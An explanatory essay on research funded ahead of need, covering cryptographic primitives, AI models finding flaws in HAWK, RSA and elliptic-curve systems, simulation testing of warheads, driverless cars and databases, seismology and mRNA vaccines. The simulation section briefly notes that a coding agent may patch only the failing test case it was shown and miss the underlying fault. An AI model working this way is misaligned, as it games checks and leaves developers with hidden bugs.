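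*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta of Bellcore, the telephone companies' laboratory, proposed a way to show that a digital document existed on a certain date without having to trust whoever recorded the date. A timestamping service would put a hash of the previous certificate into each new one, so anyone who wanted to backdate a document would have to alter every later certificate as well. Haber and Stornetta soon added Merkle trees so that one hash could cover many documents. A company they founded, Surety, sold the service and printed a hash every week in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, where nobody could alter it afterwards. The market was modest because most people who needed a date on a document were content with a notary or a filing system.

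Three of the eight references in Bitcoin's 2008 design paper are to Haber and Stornetta's work. Bitcoin's ledger is a chain of hashes much like theirs, with a Merkle tree summarising the payments in each block. The important addition was a way for strangers to agree on the next link without a company in charge. The timestamps had lain dormant for about eighteen years and the trees for about thirty. The trees came into mass use well before the signatures Merkle had designed them for.

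Zero-knowledge proofs were first described in a 1985 paper. Bitcoin created a demand for them because anyone can read its ledger. Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, 31 years after that paper, uses them to show that a payment is valid while hiding the sender, the recipient and the amount.

The new money mostly paid for engineering. For its first four years, Zcash set aside a fifth of all new coins for its founders, investors, employees and a non-profit foundation, and this funding supported a full-time team. At first, preparing a private payment took about forty seconds and more than three gigabytes of memory. By late 2018 the team had cut this to a few seconds and about forty megabytes. Other projects paid for software libraries, hash functions designed to need little computation inside a proof, and general-purpose proof systems such as SP1.

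Money also paid for scrutiny, which proved necessary. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, who worked for the company behind Zcash, found a mistake in the published method the currency relied on. The mistake would have let someone counterfeit unlimited coins. The method had been in print for about four years, and experts had read it.

Cryptocurrency developers paid for work that suited cryptocurrencies, especially very short proofs that are quick to check. Many of these proofs rely on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer would break them. Later systems that need only a hash function avoid this problem, but their proofs are much larger. Universities and corporate laboratories had supplied nearly all of the primitives before the cryptocurrency money arrived, but much of the engineering remained to be done, even though the theory was thirty years old.

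### HAWK

NIST's signature standards offered only lattice-based signatures or very large hash-based ones. In 2022, NIST therefore asked for more candidates, preferably ones that did not use structured lattices, in which a repeating pattern keeps the keys small. One candidate, HAWK, did use a structured lattice, but differently from NIST's ML-DSA standard, and its signatures were less than a quarter of the size. It survived two years of expert review and reached the third round.

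In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key length. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, supervised by a researcher who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The attack reduces the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but users would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, and compactness was the main reason to choose HAWK.

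Less than a week later, Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reported that the designers had withdrawn the scheme and argued that the evaluation had worked as it should. Wetmore works for Entrust, a security company that sells post-quantum products, but the argument is reasonable. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its failure harmed no users, and the attack doesn't apply to the other candidates. Less reassuringly, specialists had reviewed the scheme for two years and missed a flaw that a model found in two and a half days.

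The finding also makes it much cheaper to test a reserve of candidate schemes. The Hacker News (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks on which five models broke 65 to 86 per cent of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength schemes in a second tier. A funder could now pay for a serious attempt to break every candidate for less than the annual cost of a large research group.

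Checking the results may be harder. The researchers could easily confirm the HAWK attack by running it and checking that it recovered the key. Claude also sped up the best known attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. Claude took about a week to produce that result, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The attack reaches only seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in full AES, so AES itself is safe. This is also mildly good news for hash-based signatures, though only indirect evidence, because hash functions and ciphers like AES get their strength from similar repeated scrambling.

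### Factoring records

Two months after the HAWK announcement, people factored two of the challenge numbers that RSA's promoters had published long ago. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since February 2020. According to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude's help. His *RSA-896* (2026) gives the two factors, so anyone can check them by multiplying.

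Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. Unlike the HAWK result, this one did not depend on a new weakness. Claude made an old method run well on newer hardware, which would otherwise have taken scarce specialists some time.

In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, meaning that factoring it takes about as much work as trying every possible 74-bit key. The same kind of formula gives about 75 bits for RSA-896 and 110 for the 2,048-bit keys that are now the usual minimum. Factoring a 2,048-bit key would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896 did, or around a trillion GPU-years, and better software alone won't close that gap.

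But the method can also improve. In November 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that agents working with cryptographers had found a more efficient way to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and another to forge signatures made with them. Keys of this length are obsolete, but some old equipment still uses them. Kovacs reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

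Factoring has gradually become easier since 1977, and for ordinary computers the remedy has always been a longer key. Public factoring records help people choose one in time, according to Nadia Heninger, who helped set earlier records and spoke to SciTechDaily. A longer key is useless against a flaw as deep as SIKE's and inefficient against one like HAWK's. For such flaws, users need another scheme that is based on different mathematics and ready to use.

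### The first real call on the reserve

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as seeing no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum schemes at once. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

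Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the software developer Filippo Valsorda, who infers from the NSA's guidance that the most common elliptic curves, those with 256-bit keys, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source. This is informed guesswork, but nobody disputes the official advice to switch sooner.

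Researchers developed the post-quantum schemes to resist quantum computers, but the schemes were first needed urgently because AI had become good at mathematics. They were still useful because they rest on different mathematical problems from the older schemes. A funder in 2006 who expected a quantum computer by 2026 would have misjudged the threat, but the investment would still have been worthwhile. This is a strong argument for keeping varied schemes, since doing so doesn't require anyone to predict which technological shift will come.

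Having more than one scheme protects against failure only if the schemes are different enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two schemes has a 5 per cent chance of failing within ten years. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance of a discovery that breaks both, the chance of losing both is more than 3 per cent, and adding a third scheme from the same family hardly helps.

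ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, judges that the attack does not threaten the standards in practice. Breaking even the smallest keys this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks need much less computation. But the attack shows that if these schemes were scaled up in a certain way, their security would grow far more slowly than cryptographers had believed. It gets this improvement from the same structure that keeps the keys small. Anthropic reported no such improvement against unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. CIRG recommends standardising more schemes with diverse designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient. NIST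 had already begun doing this in March 2025, when it chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

A user can also combine two schemes in a hybrid, which stays secure as long as one of them is unbroken. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tried this on real web traffic with SIKE and the elliptic curve X25519. When SIKE was broken three years later, X25519 still protected any recorded connections. But X25519 is one of the curves that Valsorda now suspects, and if he is right, anyone who recorded that traffic may eventually be able to read it.

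Encryption has to change long before an attack exists, because traffic recorded now can be decrypted later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. If x + y > z, some secrets will come out too early. For example, suppose a hospital must keep medical records private for twenty years and needs five years to change its systems. If it began when NIST published its standards in 2024, it would protect all its records only if the attack came no earlier than 2049. Replacing signatures is less urgent, because most of them only have to be secure on the day someone checks them. The exceptions are signatures that depend on keys built into cars, satellites and other equipment that owners can't easily update.

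The primitives were ready in 2026, but most of the systems that needed them were not. An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with new key agreement, until 2031 to do the same with new signatures, and until 2035 to finish the migration. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have brought their own deadline forward by several years to the first half of 2027. For systems that can't change yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, so RSA still has some use as a stopgap before its planned retirement.

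Each spare scheme needs a standard, well-tested software and people who understand it, and every extra option in a program is another place for bugs. One of the easiest precautions is therefore software that lets its owners swap one scheme for another without rebuilding everything, an ability cryptographers call agility. Agility would have helped even if the December discoveries had been about lattices. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats it as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

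Failed attacks are worth paying for as well. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Researchers seldom publish attacks that didn't work, but a funder choosing between two untested schemes would learn a great deal from knowing that someone had spent $100,000 running a strong model against each and broken only one.

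## How did simulation come to replace tests that could not be run?

Cryptographers can test a scheme by attacking it. Other engineers cannot test their systems this directly, because the law forbids the test, the test would take centuries, or the failure they want to study rarely happens the same way twice. They rely on simulation tests, which replace all or part of a system with a computer model.

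Every simulation test raises the problem of *validation*, or showing that the simulation predicts what the real system would do. This is hard because the obvious method is to compare the predictions with real results, and people usually turn to simulation because real results are scarce.

### Warheads that nobody may explode

During the Cold War the United States built about 70,000 nuclear warheads and carried out more than 1,000 explosive tests. Designers also used computer models but couldn't rely on them alone. *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Zimmerman and Dorn, 2002) explains that the models contained poorly understood parameters, which designers often had to adjust before the calculations matched the test results. Different tests of the same family of warheads often needed different adjustments, according to *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025)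 by George Miller, a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design American warheads.

A model that is readjusted to fit each test can match every past test and still fail to predict the next one. Suppose it has one adjustable number, which must be 0.8 to match the first test, 1.1 for the second and 1.3 for the third. Nobody knows which value to use for the fourth. While testing continued, researchers could find that value from the fourth explosion itself.

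The tests stopped for political reasons. In 1992, after the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted them for nine months. President Clinton extended the halt the next year and asked for other ways to maintain confidence in the weapons. Advances in computing had not made the tests unnecessary, and in March 1992 Miller had told Congress that the country was "not ready today" for much tighter limits. Enabling research can thus become urgent because the law changes, as well as because technology does. The halt was not a complete surprise, since the United States had already suspended testing from 1958 to 1961 and seismologists had long studied how to detect secret explosions.

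*The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes the programme that followed, which Victor Reis led at the Department of Energy. Its planners wanted to understand a nuclear explosion well enough to calculate how ageing or a replacement part would affect it. The weapons were getting older, and the few remaining experts with experience of underground tests would soon retire. In 1993 the planners estimated that they had ten years to make computers 10,000 times as fast as the best then available. At the usual rate of progress, a doubling every eighteen months, computers would have become only about 100 times as fast in that time.

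The laboratories chose massively parallel machines, which split a calculation among thousands of processors. Thinking Machines had gone bankrupt selling this kind of computer, but the laboratories had a definite need for it and money for a decade. ASCI Red, which Intel and Sandia National Laboratories installed in 1996, was the first computer to perform a trillion operations a second, according to Sandia Lab News (2024). Science & Technology Review's *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998) gives the target as at least 100 trillion by 2004. A Livermore machine passed that speed in March 2005 (*NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record*, 2005), only a few months late.

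GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the computing effort would cost about $5.2 billion from 1996 to 2004, or a little under $600 million a year. That was roughly an eighth of the $4–5 billion a year the planners expected the whole programme to cost. Much of the rest paid for experiments on parts of the problem. Researchers at Los Alamos X-ray full-scale mock-ups as they implode, using a substitute for the explosive form of plutonium. Others in Nevada implode real plutonium, in amounts too small to start a nuclear explosion.

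Replacing the tests does not seem to have saved money, since Reis and colleagues say the new programme would cost about as much as the testing programme had. Miller puts the 1985 testing budget at only $548 million, or about $1.65 billion in today's money, so Reis and colleagues' higher figure presumably includes the laboratories' other weapons work.

### Checking the codes against old explosions

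Scientists check the new codes mainly against the archive of past tests. Miller reports that current codes can match all the tests of a broad category of warhead at once, often without much recalibration. In the example above, this would mean finding the physics that explains why the number was 0.8 in one test and 1.3 in another. A code that does this is much more believable, because its developers have less freedom to make it fit. But no single approach yet reproduces the whole archive, and the scientists already knew the results they were trying to match.

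The programme also solved a problem from the 1960s, when Livermore's scientists applied their first two-dimensional codes to nuclear tests and the explosions appeared to violate the conservation of energy. This took several decades and required new theory, better simulations and experiments.

Predicting something nobody has seen is a harder check on a simulation, and the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, provided such a check. While it was being designed, the best codes suggested that such a laser could ignite a small capsule of fusion fuel. The facility opened in 2009 but did not achieve ignition until December 2022. Three-dimensional simulations helped explain the delay by showing that small flaws distorted the implosion far more than designers had expected. Even the plastic membrane holding the capsule in place, which was only 110 nanometres thick, could substantially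 disturb the implosion.

Miller fairly counts the eventual success as support for the whole approach. But codes from laboratories with decades of test experience overestimated how well a new device would perform, and correcting them took more than ten years. Warhead codes are better constrained because they draw on data from a thousand explosions, but they deserve much less trust for a design that differs greatly from anything in the archive.

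Experiments also showed that some expert predictions were too pessimistic. Many had expected helium bubbles in ageing plutonium to merge into larger voids and weaken the metal, but researchers looked for this and did not find it. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that the plutonium cores of most weapon types would last at least 85 years. A decade later, Reis and colleagues still lacked complete data on how old plutonium behaves in a full implosion.

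*The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that in the past only nuclear tests revealed some serious problems. Miller replies that most such problems arose early in the development of modern warheads and that the codes can now explain many of them. That is a reasonable answer for refurbished versions of old designs, but designers are beginning to consider warheads that differ in some details from anything tested. Miller calls overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories and recommends a thorough outside review, the last of which was in 1999. A review would help because most of the evidence is secret, and the people who vouch for the programme in public, including Reis and Miller, helped to create it.

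The political decision could also be reversed. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear whether he meant explosions. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that new American explosions would prompt other countries to test, which would help them catch up. A year later, Bolt (2026) reported in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing* that Luckey, a defence entrepreneur, had also called for testing to resume because he wanted to know how well modern technology would hold up.

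### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Companies can test driverless cars on the road, but road tests take far too long to show how often the most serious accidents happen. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long such tests would take in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles.

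Suppose driverless cars are exactly that dangerous, so the chance of a death in any one mile is F = 0.0000000109. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn). To be 95 per cent confident that the cars are no worse than this, the company needs a run so long that cars this dangerous would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so Fn = 3.0 and n = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

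A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves in six years.

This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to answer harder questions, using a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers.

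| What the company wants to show | Miles needed, for deaths | Miles needed, for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The cars are no worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The cars are better than human drivers, if their true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including simulation. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, also published by RAND in 2016, describes the resulting dilemma. Cars that went on sale early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

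The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that the inference holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Driverless-car companies update their software constantly, so strictly speaking, each new version starts again from zero miles. A simulator, however, can put every version through the same dangerous situations before anyone rides in it.

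Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known dangers, but because every case involved a human failure, the simulations can't reveal a new kind of crash that only a computer would cause.

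### What 271 million real miles have settled

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 180 instead of more than 1,000). They had 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about three instead of 58).

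These differences are far too large to be chance. They are much larger than the 20 per cent improvement in RAND's examples, which is why Waymo could demonstrate them with comparatively few miles. The more important question is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo calculates the figures itself, but it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. It adjusts the human rates for where in each city its cars drive, and raises the human injury rate because people don't report about a third of injury crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities that get little snow.

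Independent results are good but less dramatic. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but in Austin Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to 2026 and count only crashes with injuries, show an 84 per cent reduction. Early miles in a new city may be too few to judge by, or the cars may have improved since.

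Waymo has therefore driven enough real miles to settle the question of injuries on the city streets where it operates but, as it acknowledges, not the question of deaths. Passing 275 million miles will not settle that question, because RAND's figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If Waymo's cars do reduce deaths by 80 per cent, they would probably need to drive about half a billion miles to show it against RAND's benchmark.

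The record also combines many versions of the software, so it can't establish that next month's version is safe. Waymo approves each version through a separate process that includes simulation, then uses the crash statistics to check whether those decisions were sound. Road results also reveal problems that simulation leaves out. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* looked at 45 of the worst and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

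### Making a rare failure happen again

A distributed database is a single database that runs on many computers so that it keeps working if some of them fail. Its programmers can test it as often as they like, but the worst bugs depend on exact timing. Suppose machine A sends machine B a request to add $10 to an account. B does so, but the network loses its confirmation. After thirty seconds without a reply, A sends the request again, and B adds another $10. The customer now has $10 too much. When a programmer runs the test again, the network delivers every message and nothing goes wrong.

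The start-up FoundationDB, whose founders began work in 2009, dealt with this through *deterministic simulation testing*. Its programmers built the simulator first and developed the database inside it. The method works like this:

1. The database never asks the operating system directly for the time, a random number, or access to the network or disk. It asks a layer of software that the programmers control.
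2. In a test, that layer connects to a simulator, which runs all the machines inside one program and carries out their steps one at a time.
3. The clock is just a number that the simulator moves forward. If every machine is waiting for thirty seconds to pass, the simulator adds thirty seconds and carries on at once.
4. The simulator loses messages, crashes machines and fills disks at random, but it takes all its random choices from a sequence calculated from one starting number, the seed.

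The same code with the same seed therefore produces the same run, including every message. If B's confirmation is lost in the run with seed 4,817, it will be lost every time that seed is used, so the programmer can add logging, run it again and watch the second $10 arrive. A bug that appears in one run out of 10,000 would be very hard to reproduce on real machines, but a computer can simulate 10,000 seeds overnight and report the one that failed.

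FoundationDB's simulator is easier to validate than a warhead simulation because it runs the actual database code and models only the surroundings. That model can still be wrong. If the simulated disk never silently corrupts data, the simulation won't show how the database responds to a real disk that does. Its engineers therefore also ran the database on real machines and cut their power.

The method combined repeatable random sequences and simulated clocks, which programmers had used for decades. Even after FoundationDB showed that it worked, it spread slowly, mainly because it is hard to add to an existing program. A single call to the real clock, perhaps hidden in somebody else's library, can make runs unrepeatable. Apple bought FoundationDB in 2015, and some of its former engineers later started Antithesis, a company that runs ordinary software inside a deterministic virtual computer.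 This removes most of the rewriting that had slowed the method's adoption.

Code written by AI makes simulation more attractive. An agent can change a program faster than people can review the changes, and with a failing seed it can reproduce a bug exactly and quickly check whether its repair worked. Simulation also takes less work than turning fuzz tests into specifications and proving them, though it leaves most possible runs untried. An agent may patch the failure it was shown and miss the general fault, so developers should keep some seeds back for a final check. A funder could measure the benefit fairly cheaply by giving agents the same tasks with and without a simulator, then counting the bugs that appear on real machines.

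### Who built the tools, and what checking them cost

| | Warheads | Driverless cars | Distributed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the simulation | Government laboratories | Mainly the car developers | The database's own programmers |
| How long it waited | Codes in use for decades, but fast enough computers took about ten years more | Hardly at all | Ingredients for decades, and the method for about ten years after FoundationDB |
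| What checks it | Over 1,000 past explosions and new experiments | Hundreds of millions of miles on public roads | The same code on real machines |
| Cost of checking | A large share of $4–5 billion a year | Years of running a taxi service, with some risk to the public | Small, mostly computers and engineers' time |

None of these simulation methods was finished when the need for it arose. Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015) reports that Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, speaking at a conference on the stewardship programme's twentieth anniversary, said there was "nothing off the shelf about this". Boole's algebra and Lamport's signatures were much closer to complete when engineers began using them. In all three simulation cases, the people who needed the tool built most of it themselves because they already had a specific system to simulate.

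The effort of checking a simulation depended largely on how much of the system was modeled. In the database test, nearly everything that could contain the bug was real. A driverless car simulation runs the car's real software but has to model the other drivers, and people are hard to imitate. A warhead simulation has to model the explosion itself.

The nuclear laboratories had one asset ready in 1992, their test data. Designers had made those measurements to answer the questions of the day, and few can have expected them to be the standard for checking computer codes thirty years later. Once the tests stopped, nobody could add to the archive. A funder who expects some kind of test to become illegal, dangerous or impossibly slow should therefore pay for careful records while people can still run it, even if the simulator that will use them does not exist yet.

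## Has anyone paid for such research ahead of need on purpose?

Governments have occasionally paid for research because they expected to need it, but most of the research in these histories came from people working on some other problem. Boole was not preparing for telephone exchanges, nor were the scientists who recorded America's nuclear explosions preparing for the day the explosions would stop. The United States did pay ahead of need for seismology from 1959 and, less consistently, for vaccines before 2020. Japan paid for computer research from 1982, though hardly anyone used the result.

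### Telling bombs from earthquakes

On 31 October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating an end to nuclear tests. According to *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from about 1961, the United States would sign only if there was an effective way to police the ban. Underground tests were the difficulty, because they shake the ground, as thousands of earthquakes do every year. Scientists were not sure they could tell the two apart, according to IRIS, a consortium of universities that ran seismic instruments.

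A panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research program that became Vela Uniform under the agency now called DARPA. IRIS puts the recommended budget at $18 million a year. Before 1960, seismology had received about $0.7 million.

One way to tell a bomb from an earthquake is to look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so every station records a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. But the first movement from a small event often disappears in the background noise.

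Another method compares the fast waves that travel through the body of the earth with the slower ones that travel along its surface. An explosion is compact and quick, so its surface waves are much weaker than those of an earthquake with equally strong body waves, often by a factor of about ten. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* explains that this is why the programme's engineers shaped the response of their instruments to catch surface waves from very small events.

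Both methods need records from many places that seismologists can compare directly. A worldwide network of identical stations, which the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* describes in detail, provided these records. The network originally had 123 stations, each with an accurate crystal clock and six seismometers, three for fast vibrations and three for slow ones. A test pulse at the start and end of every record showed how sensitive the instrument had been that day. USGS's *A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (1971) mentions stations in an Italian castle and an Icelandic police station.

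The network was cheap to build and run. By 1967, when it was essentially complete, Vela Uniform had put in about $9 million, American institutions more than $2.7 million, and foreign ones perhaps $6.5 million. Running it cost less than $1 million a year.

Vela's effect on treaties was slower than its sponsors had hoped. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it left underground tests legal, mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, a rule that depends on estimating an explosion's size from its seismic waves. The comprehensive ban of 1996, which has yet to take effect, has its own seismic network. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* credits Vela with the technical basis for all the American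 test-ban negotiations. That seems fair, but a treaty needed more than good detection. IRIS notes that people have rarely confused underground explosions with earthquakes in practice, so the science was good enough long before governments could agree on a comprehensive ban.

Meanwhile, the network helped settle an unrelated argument about whether continents move. During the 1960s, seismologists began locating three to five times as many earthquakes as before, with a similar gain in precision. On a map, the earthquakes fell into narrow belts, which turned out to be the edges of the plates that make up the earth's outer shell.

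The first movements provided an even sharper test. Cracks in the ocean floor cut across the undersea ridges and offset them. On the old view, slipping along the crack had pulled the two pieces of ridge apart. On the new view, fresh sea floor was spreading out from each piece, so the rock between them should slide in the opposite direction. Seismologists could work out the direction by checking whether each station first recorded a push or a pull, the same information that helps to identify a bomb. The new records cut inconsistencies in these results from about 20 per cent to under 1 per cent and showed that the new view was right.

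The National Academies' account says the network played a "key role" in this. LibreTexts' *Developing the Theory* lists precise mapping of earthquakes and volcanoes as one of four developments behind plate tectonics, along with discoveries about the sea floor and the earth's magnetic field. The network therefore deserves only part of the credit, but that is still a remarkable return on $9 million of Defense Department money.

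### Holding a spike in shape

The coronavirus that caused the 2020 pandemic enters cells using spike proteins on its surface. Each spike is compact until it meets a cell, then snaps like a spring into a long, thin shape that pulls the virus and the cell together. Antibodies are most useful if they recognise the compact shape, because once the spike has snapped it is too late. But spikes made for a vaccine tend to snap by themselves.

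Researchers learned this from another virus, RSV, which infects the lungs of young children. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces the work back to an RSV vaccine that failed in 1966. In 2013 scientists worked out the compact shape of the RSV protein and found it was a much better target. Barney Graham of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Jason McLellan and others then turned to coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, a disease first seen in 2012 that kills about a third of known patients.

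Their 2017 MERS paper described a simple way to keep the spike compact. The MERS spike protein is a chain of about 1,350 small units called amino acids. The spike can snap only if a bent section of the chain straightens into one long, rigid coil. Graham, McLellan and their colleagues replaced two neighbouring units at the bend with proline, an amino acid whose stiff ring doesn't fit into such a coil. The section can't straighten easily, so the spike stays compact, and the outer surface that antibodies recognise hardly changes. The researchers presented this as a general method for the group of viruses that includes MERS and SARS.

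The other important preparation was research on messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for the spike, so its designers need only the virus's genetic sequence. For years, cells treated synthetic mRNA as a sign of infection and became inflamed, which was the obstacle to using it. In 2005, after more than a decade of work, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania showed that replacing uridine, one of mRNA's four chemical letters, with a closely related molecule largely prevented this reaction.

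Chinese scientists published the new virus's sequence around 10 January 2020. Within days, NIH and Moderna had settled on a vaccine design with two prolines at the matching place in the spike. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, just over nine weeks after the sequence appeared. Testing whether the vaccine worked took until November, because people had to be vaccinated and then exposed to the virus in ordinary life. The earlier research saved most of the design time but could do little to shorten the trials.

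It is hard to say how much each piece contributed. AstraZeneca's vaccine used a spike without the prolines and still protected people well, so the prolines were helpful but probably not essential. The German company CureVac's vaccine used the prolines but kept ordinary uridine, and was only 48 per cent effective in its main trial, compared with about 95 per cent for Moderna's and Pfizer's. CureVac also used a lower dose and faced newer variants, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much Karikó and Weissman's change to uridine helped.

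Lalani and colleagues estimate that the US government spent $337 million (in 2022 dollars) on directly relevant research between 1985 and 2019. That was about 1 per cent of the $31.9 billion it had spent in total by March 2022, of which $29.2 billion went on buying vaccines.

Much of the $337 million was meant for other diseases. The largest part, $148 million, was a 2016 award to Moderna for a Zika vaccine. The Defense Department gave $72 million to CureVac and Moderna, and supported mRNA vaccines for several infections. NIH provided the other $116 million.

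The total also depends heavily on which spending is counted. Lalani and colleagues began with the finished vaccines, identified 205 researchers behind them, and counted an NIH grant only if one of those researchers led it and its subject was directly relevant. Another 603 grants, worth $5.9 billion, met only some of these criteria. The estimate also excludes spending by foreign governments, such as Canada's, which paid for much of the early work on the fatty particles that carry the mRNA into cells. It is best read as the minimum cost of the research that led to the vaccines.

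### What lapsed after SARS

SARS, a closely related coronavirus, had infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800 before health authorities contained it in July 2003. Researchers quickly began work on vaccines. The Chinese company Sinovac tested one in 36 volunteers in 2004, and NIH soon tested another in ten. Neither went much further because, with no patients left, nobody could test whether a vaccine prevented the disease, and buyers were unlikely.

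Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, who develop vaccines in Houston, persisted for longer. By 2016 they had manufactured a batch of SARS vaccine but could not find the money to test it in people. The vaccine might not have protected anyone against the 2020 virus, which has a somewhat different spike. But a trial would have shown whether that type of vaccine was safe, and they used much the same method for their later covid vaccine, which India authorised in December 2021.

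A drug that Pfizer put aside looks like a bigger loss. In 2003 its chemists designed a compound that blocks an enzyme coronaviruses need to copy themselves, and the company shelved it when SARS disappeared. The virus that caused the 2020 pandemic has a nearly identical enzyme. Pfizer's chemists went back to the old compound, which had to be given intravenously, and developed a related one that people could swallow. American regulators authorised the resulting pill, Paxlovid, in December 2021, almost two years into the pandemic.

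If someone had paid to develop the pill after 2003, doctors might have had it at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Pfizer had no commercial reason to do so, but a government had reason to, especially once MERS had become the second dangerous new coronavirus in ten years. This is easier to see now. Funders in 2004 also had to think about influenza, Ebola and anthrax, and funding a candidate drug for each would have cost far more than funding this one.

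### Japan's Fifth Generation

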